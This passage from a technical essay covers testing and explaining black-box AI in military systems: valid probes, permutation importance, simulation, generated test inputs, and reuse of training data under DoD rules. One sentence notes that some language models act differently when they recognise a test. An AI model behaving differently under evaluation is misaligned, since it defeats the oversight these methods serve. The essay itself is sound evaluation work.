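| Frame of an empty runway, filmed before take-off | yes | no, because the drone isn't looking for vehicles yet |
| Photograph of the same foggy truck from a phone | no, because the sensor is different | no |
| Foggy frame with a crisp shadow pasted in | no, because fog removes shadows | no |

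The relevance of a set of inputs also depends on how often each kind of input appears in it. Suppose an induced model agrees with the system on 99% of clear frames and 50% of snowy ones. On a set where half the frames are snowy, its fidelity is 74.5%. On a set from a region where one frame in 500 shows snow, its fidelity is 98.9%. Every frame in both sets may be valid, but only the second figure describes how well the model predicts the system in that region.

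### Probing where there is no data

Permutation importance is a common way to find out which factors drive a model's predictions, and it often relies on invalid probes. To score one factor, a tester takes a table of inputs and shuffles that factor's column, so that each row receives a value from some other row. The tester then runs the table through the model again and calculates

importance of factor *j* = sum over all rows of [L(*y*, *f*(*x* with factor *j* shuffled)) − L(*y*, *f*(*x*))]

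L measures the error of one prediction, so the score is the total increase in error. A tester without task labels could use the system's original outputs in place of *y*, and the score would then measure how much the shuffling changes those outputs.

Hooker and Mentch object in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019) that shuffling breaks the connections between factors. If a medical model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. The model has no data on pregnant men, but it still returns predictions for them, and these count towards the score.

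To measure the effect, Hooker and Mentch generated data from a known rule. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten factors plus a little noise. Five factors had a weight of 1, one had no effect, and the other four had weights from 0.5 to 1.5. They trained random forests and small neural networks on 2,000 examples in each of 50 runs. When all the factors were independent, the permutation scores put them in the right order. Then they made two of the factors with a weight of 1 rise and fall together, with a correlation setting of 0.9. The scores ranked these two above the three others with the same weight, and often above a factor with a weight of 1.2.

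More data removed the exaggeration only when the two factors were weakly linked. In a second experiment, Hooker and Mentch gave the linked factors a weight of 0.8 and varied the number of examples from 100 to 5,000. When the link was strong, the exaggeration shrank but was still there at 5,000.

A simpler case with two closely linked factors, only one of which affected the outcome, shows why. In nearly all the examples, both factors were low or both were high, and there the forest learned the rule correctly. Where one was high and the other low, it had almost no examples, and its predictions depended on both factors. Shuffling spreads the probes across all these combinations, so a factor with no effect on the outcome can look important. Linear models kept the right order in the main experiment because they extend the same straight-line rule into regions where they have no data.

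Hooker and Mentch compared the scores with the rule behind the data, but a tester has to compare them with the system. By that standard the scores are not exactly wrong, because the forest does respond to the second factor in the corners. The scores mislead the tester only if no real input falls in those corners.

Hooker and Mentch recommend, among other remedies, conditional permutation, which gives each row only values that could occur with its other factors. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, also blame extrapolation and propose three methods that reduce or eliminate it. One uses knockoffs, artificial columns that keep a factor's relationships with the other factors.

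These methods keep the probes realistic, but they can't show which of two factors matters when one can be predicted from the other. In the drone's table of 100 frames, every clear frame has a shadow and no foggy frame does. If the tester shuffles the shadow column only among frames with the same weather, its values stay the same, so shadow scores zero. Fog also scores zero if the tester shuffles it only among frames with the same shadow value. The system responds to at least one of the two, but the tester can't tell which, even though every probe was valid.

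A system may also respond differently to artificial probes than to real inputs, as some language models do when they recognise a test.

### When two cues nearly always agree

Real inputs leave the same gap when two cues usually occur together. Porter and colleagues gave the example of a car that finds the edge of the road by the rise in the ground beside it, and so drives off a cliff. Suppose a tester has 18,445 representative inputs for that car, enough to measure fidelity to within one percentage point, and the rise and the road's edge agree in 99.5% of them. The two cues then differ in only about 92 inputs. If the car follows the rise, an induced model based on the edge will still have a fidelity of about 99.5%, and most testers would accept it.

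Those 92 inputs would be enough to answer the question if the tester looked at them separately from the rest. But the tester can pick them out only if someone has recorded both cues for every input, which nobody will do unless they already suspect the rise. The 92 may also be less varied than they seem, because at ten frames a second they could all come from nine seconds of driving past one flat verge.

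So the tester needs two sets of inputs. A *representative set* contains situations in the proportions that occur in use, and it shows how often the induced model is right. A *diagnostic set* contains situations in which the possible cues disagree, and it shows which cue the system follows. For the car, the tester would want all four of these combinations:

| | Ground rises | Ground doesn't rise |
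|---|---|---|
| Edge of the road | kerb | flat verge, cliff |
| Not the edge | speed hump | open tarmac |

A car that follows the edge will react to the kerb and the flat verge, while one that follows the rise will react to the kerb and the speed hump. Testers need only a few verges and humps to tell which cue the car uses. If its reaction matches its real cue 90% of the time, the majority result of ten independent trials at these places has a 99.8% chance of identifying the right cue. Finding ten such places by random driving would take about 2,000 inputs, so looking for them deliberately is much more efficient.

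The tester should calculate fidelity separately for the representative and diagnostic inputs. If the induced model uses the wrong cue, for example, adding 1,000 diagnostic inputs to the 18,445 representative ones would lower fidelity from 99.5% to about 94.4%. The combined figure doesn't measure fidelity in ordinary driving or in the places where the cues disagree.

A diagnostic set can separate only the cues somebody has thought of. If the car follows a painted line that runs along every kerb and every flat verge, the four combinations in the table will make it look as if it follows the edge. Adding the line as a third cue doubles the number of combinations to eight.

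The data contain no examples of a road edge with no rise or of a pregnant man. The tester should probe the first case, because roads do run along cliffs, and ignore the second as invalid. Nothing in the data distinguishes the two cases, so the tester needs advice from people who know roads.

### Recorded missions

Porter and colleagues consider recordings of real missions a reasonable source of inputs for a system that only classifies what it receives. Recordings are much less useful for a system that chooses its own actions, because those actions would have changed what its sensors picked up next.

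But the recordings may come from a different sensor. Even sensors of the same class can differ in format, quality and resolution, and neural networks can be sensitive to these differences. Porter and colleagues therefore advise testers to match the source of the data to the system's own sensor as closely as they can. Common data formats would let the drone's software read files from an older camera, for example, but they would not restore detail that the older camera never captured. If a truck covers 20 pixels in the old footage and 60 in the new, the camera system may use cues in one that are missing from the other.

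The tester can measure this mismatch by mounting both cameras on one aircraft and running each pair of frames through the system. If the outputs match on all 299 of 299 independent pairs, the tester can be 95% confident that switching cameras changes fewer than 1% of outputs in the conditions of those flights. If the outputs often differ, the old archive may still help the tester think of factors to check, but it shouldn't count towards fidelity.

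Recordings also reflect people's decisions about when to fly. If commanders have always kept the drone on the ground in fog, even a very large archive will contain no flights in fog. The archive represents past use accurately, but it can't help a commander who is considering allowing such flights.

Combat data are especially hard to obtain. The Department of Defense notes in its September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems that adversaries hide their plans and mislead observers. Old recordings show what an enemy did before, perhaps against a different system.

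Porter and colleagues recommend building recording equipment into these systems from the start, along with a secure way to collect and share the data. Exercises and missions would then supply test inputs as a by-product, all from the right sensor. The representative set would grow steadily, but diagnostic inputs would be added only as fast as unusual situations occurred.

### Simulation and its circle

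In a simulator, a tester can put a cliff beside any road, or remove a truck's shadow without adding fog. One of the Department of Defense's suggestions for data problems is automatic domain randomisation, in which a program varies the simulated conditions at random. If the program sets the road's edge and the height of the ground independently, with equal chances, the two cues will disagree in about half the scenes, or about 9,200 out of 18,445 instead of 92. Some of the random combinations will be impossible in reality, though, and the simulator may misrepresent the possible ones.

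Porter and colleagues describe a catch-22. Since a simulator can't reproduce everything in the physical world, testers must confirm that it includes whatever matters to the system. But they are building an induced model because they don't know what matters to the system. Suppose a camera system relies on shadows, and the simulator draws a soft grey patch under every truck instead of a true shadow. A tester who didn't know to check the shadows would probably check the trucks and approve the simulator.

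Testers can partly avoid this circularity by comparing the system's outputs instead of checking the simulator factor by factor. They rebuild a real scene in the simulator and run both versions through the system. If the outputs differ, the simulator lacks something that matters, even if nobody can yet identify it.

Testers should compare the results scene by scene. Suppose the camera system errs on 100 of 1,000 real frames and on 100 of their 1,000 simulated copies, but only 20 of the errors occur on the same scenes. The error rates are the same, but on 160 scenes the system is right on one version and wrong on the other. The Department of Defense similarly advises testers to compare the variability of live and simulated results as well as their averages, and to analyse the two sets of results together to find where the simulation departs from reality.

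The guidebook also describes fitting a *meta-model*, a simpler statistical model of the simulator's results, and then checking its key factors against real observations. This is close to model induction, and it lets testers improve the simulator in rounds. If a tree grown from simulated frames splits on shadow, the tester compares the simulated shadows with real ones, corrects the simulator and grows the tree again. But this can't reveal a factor that the simulator leaves out. If the simulated trucks have no shadows, adding more simulated frames won't show that the system uses shadows. The tester also can't compare outputs for a scene that has no real counterpart, such as the car at the cliff, and such scenes are often why testers want a simulator.

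Some programmes try to avoid choosing factors by copying a real place in full. Porter and colleagues describe using lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, to map an entire test range or course. This takes a great deal of work, and even a perfect copy contains only that site's terrain. The simulation may also run slower than real time. Running 18,445 ten-second scenes takes 51 hours at normal speed and 102 hours at half speed. The Department of Defense adds that some decision software works properly only in real time, so running the simulator faster can make the results less realistic.

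Jodat (2026), in *Advancing Cyber-Physical Systems Testing with Machine Learning*, describes two more difficulties. Simulators take a lot of resources to run, and they can be *flaky*, meaning that the same test can pass on one run and fail on the next. An induced model fitted to single runs may pick up some of this noise. In Jodat's case studies of driving, networking and industrial control, flaky results had little effect on the explanations learned from them. But stable explanations can still be wrong about the real world, since a simulator may misrepresent a shadow in the same way every time.

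The Department of Defense concludes that simulation works best alongside live testing and should not replace it. Where practical, it wants testers to run the exact software from the real system inside the simulator. It also prefers government-owned simulators, so that the developer's goals don't influence the results. These steps remove some sources of error, but the department still lists the "reality gap" between simulated and physical sensor data as a technical challenge.

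### Live trials

In a live trial, real light reaches the real sensor, so the validity of the inputs is rarely in doubt. They may still not be relevant, because the terrain and weather at a test range can differ from those where the system will be used, and the people playing the enemy may not behave as a real enemy would.

Live trials are expensive, and programmes already compete for range time. Trials are also dangerous while nobody understands how the system makes decisions. Porter and colleagues report a consensus that testers will first use simulations to obtain a limited safety release, which allows some live testing. Companies that make self-driving cars have instead tested large fleets on public roads, but Porter and colleagues don't consider this realistic for military systems.

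Since live trials are scarce, it makes sense to use many of them on diagnostic inputs. The car's tester could make ten slow runs at each of a kerb, a flat verge, a speed hump and open tarmac, 40 runs in all. If the car keeps crossing the flat verge and stopping at the hump, the tester has good evidence that it stops because the ground rises, without going near a cliff. The car might still detect a steep drop in some other way, so the tester could add a few runs towards a shallow step down. If the car rolls over the step as well, there is a strong case for keeping it away from cliffs.

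Forty runs say little about the car's average performance, so this plan works only if recordings or routine driving supply the representative set.

### Generated inputs

A test generator makes new inputs by program, usually by altering existing ones. Riccio and Tonella divide generators for images into three families:

- *Pixel changes.* The program adds noise, dark patches or changes in lighting to a real image. The results stay close to the original and often resemble an attacker's tricks more than anything a camera would record.
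- *Generative networks.* A network learns to turn a short list of numbers into an image, and the program changes the numbers. The results can be realistic and quite unlike the original, but their quality depends on the network and its training data.
- *Models of the subject.* The program describes the image in meaningful terms and alters the description. For a handwritten digit, it might move the points that define the pen strokes. Such changes can stay realistic, but somebody has to supply a good description first, which is much harder for a street than for a digit.

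One study tested five input generators on three classification tasks. Two automated validators and 220 people recruited through a crowdsourcing platform judged whether the generated images were valid. The automated validators accepted 84% of the images and agreed with the human judgements 78% of the time.

If that rate of agreement held for all the images, humans would have accepted between 62% and 94% of them, depending on which way the disagreements went. A human could therefore reject between 600 and 3,800 of 10,000 generated probes. The valid probes are also not representative, because these generators search for inputs that make the system fail.

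The generators also assume that a small change to an input doesn't change the correct answer, but Riccio and Tonella found that it sometimes does. For example, an altered 4 might look like a 9. That would make a count of the system's errors inaccurate, but it wouldn't affect the fitting of an induced model, which uses only the system's outputs.

Automated validators may reject valid images that differ from their training data, a weakness that matters more for model induction. Both validators in the study use an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder learns from the same data as the system under test, so it rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The validator rejects an image if the rebuilding error is too large, so in effect it measures how closely the image resembles the training data. Riccio and Tonella found that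 validators struggled with complex images and with simple ones that differed from the original dataset but that humans still considered valid. If a car's training data contained only roads with kerbs, such a validator might reject the cliff, the probe the tester most needs.

Generators of tabular data face the same difficulty. *Data Synthesis for Testing Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (Saha, Aggarwal and Hans, 2021) describes AITEST, a program that learns from the training data how each column varies and which columns go together. If the data contain no married people under 20, it won't generate any. This keeps out absurd rows, but it also excludes realistic ones that the data lack, such as a married 19-year-old. Users can correct this by adding or changing rules. They can also change the proportions before the model being tested is used in a new region, for instance from three men for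 every two women to equal numbers.

AITEST then uses TREPAN to grow a decision tree from the system's answers, and spreads its test cases equally over the tree's branches. Rare branches get as many tests as common ones, which helps testers check the rule behind each branch. To estimate how often the tree agrees with the system in use, testers would have to weight each branch's results by how often real inputs reach it.

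More recent work deals with several alterations at once. *TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) starts from the simplest assumption, that alterations act independently. A classifier that is right on 90% of blurred images and 80% of low-contrast ones should then be right on 72% of images with both. Real combinations often behave differently, so TestifAI runs the tests with one or two alterations and trains a random forest to predict the results for three or four. On four image tasks and one language task, its estimates of overall accuracy were off by less than 7%, with 60–80% fewer runs. Because it skips the tests it predicts, it could miss an effect that appears only when three alterations coincide.

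Arif and colleagues let experts in the field decide which alterations are plausible. They also tried to measure plausibility with Kernel Inception Distance, which measures how far a group of altered images is from the group of originals. For driving scenes, scores up to about 0.06 generally seemed acceptable. Two mixtures of alterations with the same total severity scored about 0.04 and 0.09, so severity alone was a poor measure of plausibility. In another collection of images, pictures with the same score were sometimes recognisable and sometimes not. A tester can use such a score to sort generated frames for review, but a person still has to judge the doubtful ones.

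### Advice on data and black boxes

The challenges of data and black-box components overlap because the patterns a learned component uses depend on its training data as well as its design, though the Department of Defense's guidebook treats the two separately. Testers are uncertain whether the training data were representative and whether the developers chose a suitable model. According to the guidebook, testers can measure these uncertainties only statistically and through extensive testing.

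It advises testers to look for mismatches between the available data and the actual task, to establish whether synthetic data is credible, and to expect that datasets will need updating as new operational situations arise. It also lists ten methods for black-box components, including automated searches for outliers and boundaries, instruments that record how the system reaches decisions, and further testing after the military accepts the system.

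Many of these methods can supply diagnostic inputs. For example, a boundary search looks for places where a small change in conditions alters the system's behaviour, and the tester can then examine which cue changed. Testing after acceptance adds representative inputs from real use, but they come too late for the decision to accept the system. The guidebook's sections on data and black boxes do not specify how many inputs testers need or how they should divide their effort between diagnostic and representative inputs.

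The Department of Defense warns that vendors may claim key data as proprietary, or use labels and formats that independent testers can't interpret. In its advice on simulation, it adds that programmes may have to negotiate contracts that make the decision software available to testers. Without that software, testers can't run the real system in a simulator, however good the simulated roads are.

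## Can the training data be used again for testing?

Developers and testers draw on the same stock of recordings, which has to supply frames for training the system, choosing between versions of it, measuring its accuracy, and fitting and checking the induced model. Reusing the training frames for testing would ease the shortage of recordings, but whether it is safe depends on what the tester wants to learn from them.

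### Dividing 100,000 frames

Suppose the drone programme owns 100,000 frames, one in 500 of which shows snow, and divides them as follows.

| Use | Frames | Snowy frames | What the shortage costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the system | 60,000 | 120 | more errors than with all 100,000 |
| Choosing between versions | 10,000 | 20 | a gap of 0.3 points between two versions could easily be luck |
| Measuring accuracy | 10,000 | 20 | the result may be off by 1.4 points |
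| Fitting the induced model | 10,000 | 20 | too few for a guarantee on a tree five questions deep, which takes at least 13,100 |
| Checking the induced model | 10,000 | 20 | the result may be off by 1.4 points |

Developers have good reason to resist this split. If, for example, a system's error rate halves each time its training data quadruples, a system that gets 10% of inputs wrong after training on 60,000 frames would get only about 7.7% wrong after training on all 100,000. The developers could train a final version on all the data after testing, but nobody would have tested that version. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets the Department of Defense's procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled systems, warns that several training runs on the same inputs can produce different models.

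The check is least reliable in rare conditions, because the checking set has few examples of them. If the induced model agrees with the system on all 20 snowy frames in the checking set, the true rate of disagreement in snow could still be as high as 14%.

Two of the five uses can share frames. Once the system and the induced model are both final, a tester can run the same 20,000 frames through each and measure accuracy and fidelity together, which narrows both margins to about one point. The frames for choosing between versions may not be reusable for testing, because the final system may have trained on them. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems, developers retrain the selected model on the training and validation data combined. The tester should therefore ask whether this happened. If it did, those frames count as training data, which raises the total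 from 60,000 to 70,000.

### Measuring accuracy

Training frames can't be used to measure accuracy. A program could store every training frame with its label, return the stored label when it sees one of those frames, and answer "car" to everything else. It would score 100% on the training frames, but 50% in operations if half the vehicles there are trucks.

Real systems overfit less crudely, but for a similar reason. Porter and colleagues point out that many strategies work on one sample of an environment but fail on average across other samples. A system that adopts one of these strategies performs better on its training data and worse elsewhere.

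Setting some frames aside helps only if no information about them reaches the training process. If any does, this *leakage* makes the test score too high. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also re-examined studies of civil war in which complex models appeared to predict much better than older statistical ones. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not do substantially better.

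Splitting video frames at random can easily leak information from the training set into the test set. If a random 70% of the drone's frames go into training, 91% of the others will have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set, filmed a tenth of a second earlier or later. A system that had memorised the neighbour would probably get the test frame right too. The Department of Defense says that the independent test data must have "no common instance" with the other datasets, but neighbouring frames are different instances, so this split could technically comply. The programme can avoid the problem by assigning each whole flight to either training or testing.

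The order of the data preparation steps also matters. The Department of Defense's guidebook lists cleaning, transforming, normalising, augmenting and then partitioning. Augmenting includes filling in missing values from averages and creating synthetic data. A team that followed this order literally might make four altered copies of every frame before dividing the data. If it then put a random 70% of the images into the training set, more than 99% of the test images would have another version of the same frame in the training set. Dividing the original data by flight before augmenting it prevents this.

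### Using one test set many times

A test set also loses value each time somebody makes a decision based on its results. Suppose 100 programs guess "truck" or "car" at random on 1,000 test frames. A developer reverses the answers of every program that scored below 50%, then lets all 100 vote. The majority will be right on about 60% of those 1,000 frames, but only half the time on new frames. The developer learned something about the test labels from the scores alone, even though no program trained on the test frames.

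A tester who keeps revising an induced model has the same problem. If they check a tree, change it in light of the score, and check it again on the same frames, the later scores are no longer independent of those frames. The amount of damage depends on how much each check reveals. Suppose the tester makes ten checks and learns each time only whether the tree passed. There are at most 1,023 trees that the process could ever check, because each one depends on the sequence of passes and failures before it. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them at once gives

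*n* ≥ ln(2 × 1,023 ÷ 0.05) ÷ 0.0002

or about 53,000 frames for a margin of one point, compared with 18,445 for a single check. If the tester sees each score to the nearest whole percentage point, the number of possible trees grows so much that the bound rises to about 226,000. Asking for less detail is therefore a cheap way to make a test set last longer.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues built a more flexible version of this idea in *The Reusable Holdout*. In their method, the analyst can use the held-out data only through a program. When the analyst asks for a score, the program calculates it on both the training data and the held-out data. If the two scores are close, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. For model induction, the training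 data would be the frames used to fit the tree.

These bounds cover the worst case, and reuse may do less damage in practice. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new photographs for one of the most heavily reused test sets in the field, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the classifiers that had done best on the old test set generally did best on the new one. If years of reuse had mainly favoured classifiers that happened to suit the old photographs, the ranking should have changed much more. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to the new images being slightly harder, so a small difference in how the photographs were collected probably mattered more than years of reuse. This is somewhat reassuring for a tester who checks a tree several times on thousands of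 frames, but much less so for one who has only 20 snowy frames.

### Fitting the induced model

Reusing training data for testing is a problem because a system can behave differently on inputs it was trained on. The system's inflated accuracy on those inputs is not in itself a problem, since fitting an induced model doesn't require the correct answers.

Suppose the camera system classifies every training frame correctly, including the foggy ones. On those frames *f*(*x*) = *y*(*x*), so

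share of frames on which *g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*) = share of frames on which *g*(*x*) ≠ *y*(*x*)

The tree-growing program would produce the same tree from the system's outputs as from the task labels. It would also produce that tree for any other system that fits the data perfectly, including the program that looks up stored frames. The tree therefore describes only the dataset. In the running example, the tree would classify long vehicles as trucks and short ones as cars, with a fidelity of 100% on the training frames. On new frames, its fidelity would be 90% overall and 60% in fog, because it would predict none of the system's errors.

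Even an imperfect fit to the training data can cause this failure. On new frames, the system answers "car" for 80% of foggy trucks. The next table shows what happens if it makes that mistake less often on its training frames. The training set has the same mix of vehicles and weather as operations. In every row except the first, the system errs on 2.5% of clear training frames, the same rate as on new clear frames.

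| Foggy trucks in the training data that the system calls cars | Questions in the induced tree | Fidelity on training frames | Fidelity on new frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | length | 100% | 90% |
| 45% | length | 93.5% | 90% |
| 75% | length, shadow | 95.5% | 96% |

At a failure rate of 45%, most foggy trucks in the training data still get the answer "truck". A question about shadow would not change the most common answer at any leaf, so it wouldn't improve the tree's predictions. Once the rate passes 50%, the tree can reproduce the failure. A tester can detect the failure below this threshold by recording the proportion of each answer at every leaf. If 45% of long vehicles without shadows get the answer "car", compared with 2.5% of those with shadows, the difference is an obvious warning even though the tree makes the same prediction for both.

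Confidence scores can help as well. A system that gets every training frame right may still report a confidence of 0.99 for trucks in clear weather and 0.70 for trucks in fog. An induced model fitted to those scores could capture this difference. But long training tends to push confidence on the training data close to 1, so the difference may be too small to detect.

Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN was already reusing networks' training examples in 1996, without any relabelling by hand, although Porter and colleagues describe reuse as a matter of speculation. TREPAN's high fidelity on test examples shows that reuse can work, but only to a point, since it also relied on made-up examples and the networks were small, with far less capacity to memorise than modern ones.

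### How much do systems memorise?

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the labels on photographs with random ones. Standard image networks still learned to give the assigned label for every training photograph. A tester who probed such a network only with its training photographs would be fitting a model to random labels. The experiment shows that networks can memorize labels, but since most training data has real patterns, it does not show that they usually do.

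Feldman proposed a way to measure the effect for a single example in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*:

memorisation = chance of the right answer after training with the example − chance of the right answer after training without it

If the camera system gets every foggy truck in its training data right but only 20% of new ones, a typical foggy truck has a memorisation score of 80 points. For clear frames, the score is about 2.5 points. Feldman argued that memorising rare and unusual examples can be necessary for the best accuracy, because the system sees too few of them to learn a general rule. If so, training data is least trustworthy as a source of probes in the rare conditions where testers already have few frames.

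Shokri, Stronati and colleagues showed in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that someone who sees only a model's outputs can often tell whether a particular record was in its training data. They were concerned about privacy, but their attack works only because models respond differently to records they have trained on.

### What the training data leaves out

Even if a system memorised nothing, its training data would be a poor guide to its behaviour in situations the data doesn't cover, which are also where it is most likely to fail. If no training flight took place in snow, reusing the data won't show how the system behaves in snow. If the training roads all had kerbs, the frames can't show which of the two cues for the road's edge the system relies on.

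Developers may have widened these gaps while preparing the data. The Department of Defense's guidebook says that cleaning can include removing outliers, which for the drone might mean the murkiest frames. It also warns about overrepresented subjects. A model trained on too many pictures of giraffes may report giraffes in pictures that contain none, a fault known as "giraffing". A tester who fits an induced model to the same pictures will also give giraffes too much weight. The raw recordings, before cleaning or rebalancing, are therefore better probes than the finished training set.

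Porter and colleagues agree in principle with proposals that testers verify and validate training data as well as the system, but they see scale as one of the main obstacles.

### Does it matter which data the importance scores come from?

The same question arises with permutation importance, the score a tester gets by shuffling one factor's values. According to Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, scores from training data show how much the model relies on a factor for its predictions, while scores from test data show how much the factor contributes to performance on unseen data.

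Suppose a model trained on a small sample has learned to add three times the value of a factor that has nothing to do with the outcome. Shuffling this factor makes the predictions worse on the training data, because the model has fitted chance patterns there. On new data the factor doesn't improve the predictions, so shuffling it doesn't make them worse on average, and its score is about zero. Someone deciding which factors are worth measuring should use the score from new data.

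A tester doing model induction wants to know whether the system responds to the factor, even if the factor isn't useful. If the tester compares the shuffled predictions with the system's original outputs instead of the correct answers, the result in this example is the same on both datasets. For a factor with a variance of 1, shuffling produces a mean squared change in the prediction of 18. Using training data does no harm here because the model applies the same weight everywhere. A network that has memorised individual frames may respond differently close to them, so the tester should still repeat the calculation on some new frames.

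### What reuse is good for

Testers can safely use training data to suggest what to test next. If a tree grown from training frames splits on shadow, the tester has a reason to collect frames under heavy cloud. A wrong suggestion does no harm as long as someone checks it on new frames before relying on it. However, testers can't safely rule out fog as a problem because the tree has no split on fog, since the system may have memorised its foggy training frames.

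Reusing training data can also reveal bad strategies early. Porter and colleagues note that showing a system will obviously fail takes much less evidence than showing it will meet a high standard. They cite researchers in DARPA's explainable AI programme who used model induction on game-playing systems and found strategies that plainly would not work beyond the training set. But if a system fits its training data perfectly, the bad strategy may reflect a pattern in the dataset rather than how the system works. A few trials without the suspected cue should show which it is before anyone sends the system back for redesign.

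Training frames are more informative after the tester alters them. A system may have memorised the right answer for a sunny frame of a truck, but not for the same frame with the shadow painted out. If the answer changes to "car", the tester has learned that removing the shadow affects the system's answer, which the label could not have shown. The tester should find out which alterations the developers used in training, since the system may have memorised those versions too. Altered frames must also pass the usual validity tests.

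Another option, which needs the developers' help, is *k-fold cross-validation*. As the Department of Defense's guidebook describes it, developers divide their data into *k* groups, train a model on all but one, check it on the group left out, and repeat until each group has been left out once. With 70,000 frames and five groups, they train five models on 56,000 frames each. If they save the outputs, the tester gets one for each of the 70,000 frames, from a model that had not trained on that frame. These outputs would include errors in fog. But they come from five models similar to the delivered system, and Jagielski and colleagues' clothing networks showed that even networks with the same data and training procedure can give different outputs. The saved outputs are therefore a good source of hypotheses about the delivered system, which the tester then has to check directly.

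### Measuring the bias

A tester can measure how much reuse distorts the induced model by growing a tree from some of the training frames and comparing its fidelity on different sets of frames. For a camera system that fits its training data perfectly, the results would be as follows.

| Frames | Did the system train on them? | Did the tester grow the tree from them? | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
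| 5,000 training frames | yes | yes | 100% |
| 5,000 other training frames | yes | no | 100% |
| 5,000 held-out frames | no | no | 90% |

The tree has not overfitted, because its fidelity is no lower on the other training frames than on those used to grow it. Fidelity drops on the held-out frames because the system behaves differently on data it trained on. A tester who kept back some training frames and checked the tree only on those would have reported perfect fidelity, because those frames were new to the tree but not to the system.

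With 5,000 frames in each group and fidelities near 95%, a gap of more than about 0.9 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison is fair only if the held-out frames come from the same mix of flights as the training frames. Otherwise, the gap might reflect a change in weather or camera. The tester should also calculate the gap separately for each condition. In this example, it is 40 points in fog and 2.5 points in clear weather.

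If the gaps are small in every condition that matters, the tester can reasonably fit the induced model to training frames and save the held-out ones for checking. In the split of 100,000, this would free 10,000 frames to add to the 20,000 shared by the accuracy test and the fidelity check, narrowing the margin from about 1.0 to 0.8 points. The tester always needs some held-out frames, because they are the only way to find out whether reuse was safe.

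### Systems that don't fit their data perfectly

The case against reusing training data is weaker for systems that train on so much data that they go through it only once or a few times and still make errors on it. If a system gets a training frame wrong even though training gave it the correct answer, it probably makes similar errors on new frames. In the earlier example, the tree recovered the rule about shadows when the system misclassified 75% of foggy trucks in training.

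A small average gap in error rate between training and new data can hide a large gap in rare conditions. Suppose a system errs on 10% of snowy training frames and 60% of new snowy frames, but performs the same on both sets in all other weather. If one frame in 500 is snowy in each set, the overall error rates differ by only 0.1 percentage points, so testers could easily miss the problem unless they measured errors on snowy frames separately.

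Even a single pass through the data may train the system on nearly the same input many times. At ten frames a second, a truck that stays in view for ten seconds supplies 100 nearly identical training frames. Finding inputs that are definitely new also becomes harder as the training data grows, and this problem is particularly serious for language models.

### What the official rules require

The strictest rules come from the Department of Defense's manual on operational testing, which took effect in December 2024. It defines four kinds of dataset and prohibits programmes from using training datasets to evaluate operational performance. It doesn't assign any of the four to model induction, so the last column below is a suggestion based on the manual's definitions.

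| Dataset | Purpose in the manual | Suitable role in model induction |
|---|---|---|
| Training | training the model | suggesting hypotheses |
| Validation | assessing learning and tuning the settings that control it | the same as training data, if the final model trained on it |
| Test, shared by developers and testers | assessing the finished model's capabilities and limitations | fitting the induced model |
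| Independent test, withheld from developers | evaluating operational performance | checking the induced model |

On a plain reading, the ban doesn't prevent a tester from fitting an induced model to training data, since fitting a model is not itself an evaluation of performance. It would prevent the tester from offering the model's fidelity on that data as evidence of how the system performs in operations. The manual also requires programme managers to give test organisations access to the training data and its accompanying notes, which makes reuse practical.

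The independent dataset must be operationally representative and include examples unlike the training data. The manual provides for adding to it over time, which also limits the damage from repeated use. The manual suggests judging whether a test is adequate by how similar the test data is to the training data. These rules focus on supervised learning, in which a system trains on labelled examples, as the drone's camera system does. They exclude generative AI and reinforcement learning, so they wouldn't apply to steering software that learned by trial and reward.

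The manual still appears to be in force. The department is now also called the Department of War, and its *DoW Manuals & Publications*, which has entries as recent as July 2026, lists the manual under its original date with no changes.

The rules are looser earlier in development. The Department of Defense's guidebook of February 2025 says it is common to set aside 10% to 30% of the data for testing, and that developers may divide this further into a set for themselves and one or more for outside testers. For the drone, that would be 10,000 to 30,000 frames to cover accuracy, fitting and checking. The guidebook recommends that testers help divide the data and says the parts should be statistically similar. This makes the comparison fair, but it also means that the test frames will lack whatever the archive lacks.

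The guidebook is advice, not policy. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the Department of Defense office responsible for testing during development, says that formally approved policy is not yet available and refers readers to the guidebook in the meantime. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the US military's acquisition university, had listed no replacement for the guidebook by April 2026.

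Medical regulators deal with a related problem, because a manufacturer may want to test several versions of a product on the same patients' scans. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has two guidance documents on software that marks possible abnormalities in scans: *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) and *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022). Both treat the reuse of test data as a separate topic, and the FDA's website still listed both as final in 2026. Neither is an enforceable ban on reuse, since manufacturers may take another approach if it satisfies the law.

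Some of the regulations behind the guidance are binding. For one class of these products, which includes software for finding breast cancer on mammograms, the FDA requires manufacturers to describe in detail the test methods and datasets they specified in advance. The test data must also contain enough cases from each important patient group and type of scan to estimate performance separately for each. A manufacturer that reused an old set of scans would still have to meet both requirements.

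## When must data be relabelled, and what does that cost?

Training frames that would make good probes may still lack a label the tester needs. Porter and colleagues guessed that reusing training data would take "huge efforts to relabel". The amount of work depends on which labels are missing, how many frames need them, and whether a person has to supply them. Relabelling a memorised frame does not make it a better guide to how the system behaves on new frames.

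### Which labels are missing

Tables often need no new labels. For example, people could already read the columns in the diabetes records, so Bastani and colleagues could grow trees from them directly. But a table can lack a column needed for a test. To test whether the tree's rule about fungal nail infections reflected recent visits to a doctor, somebody would have to add a column for those visits.

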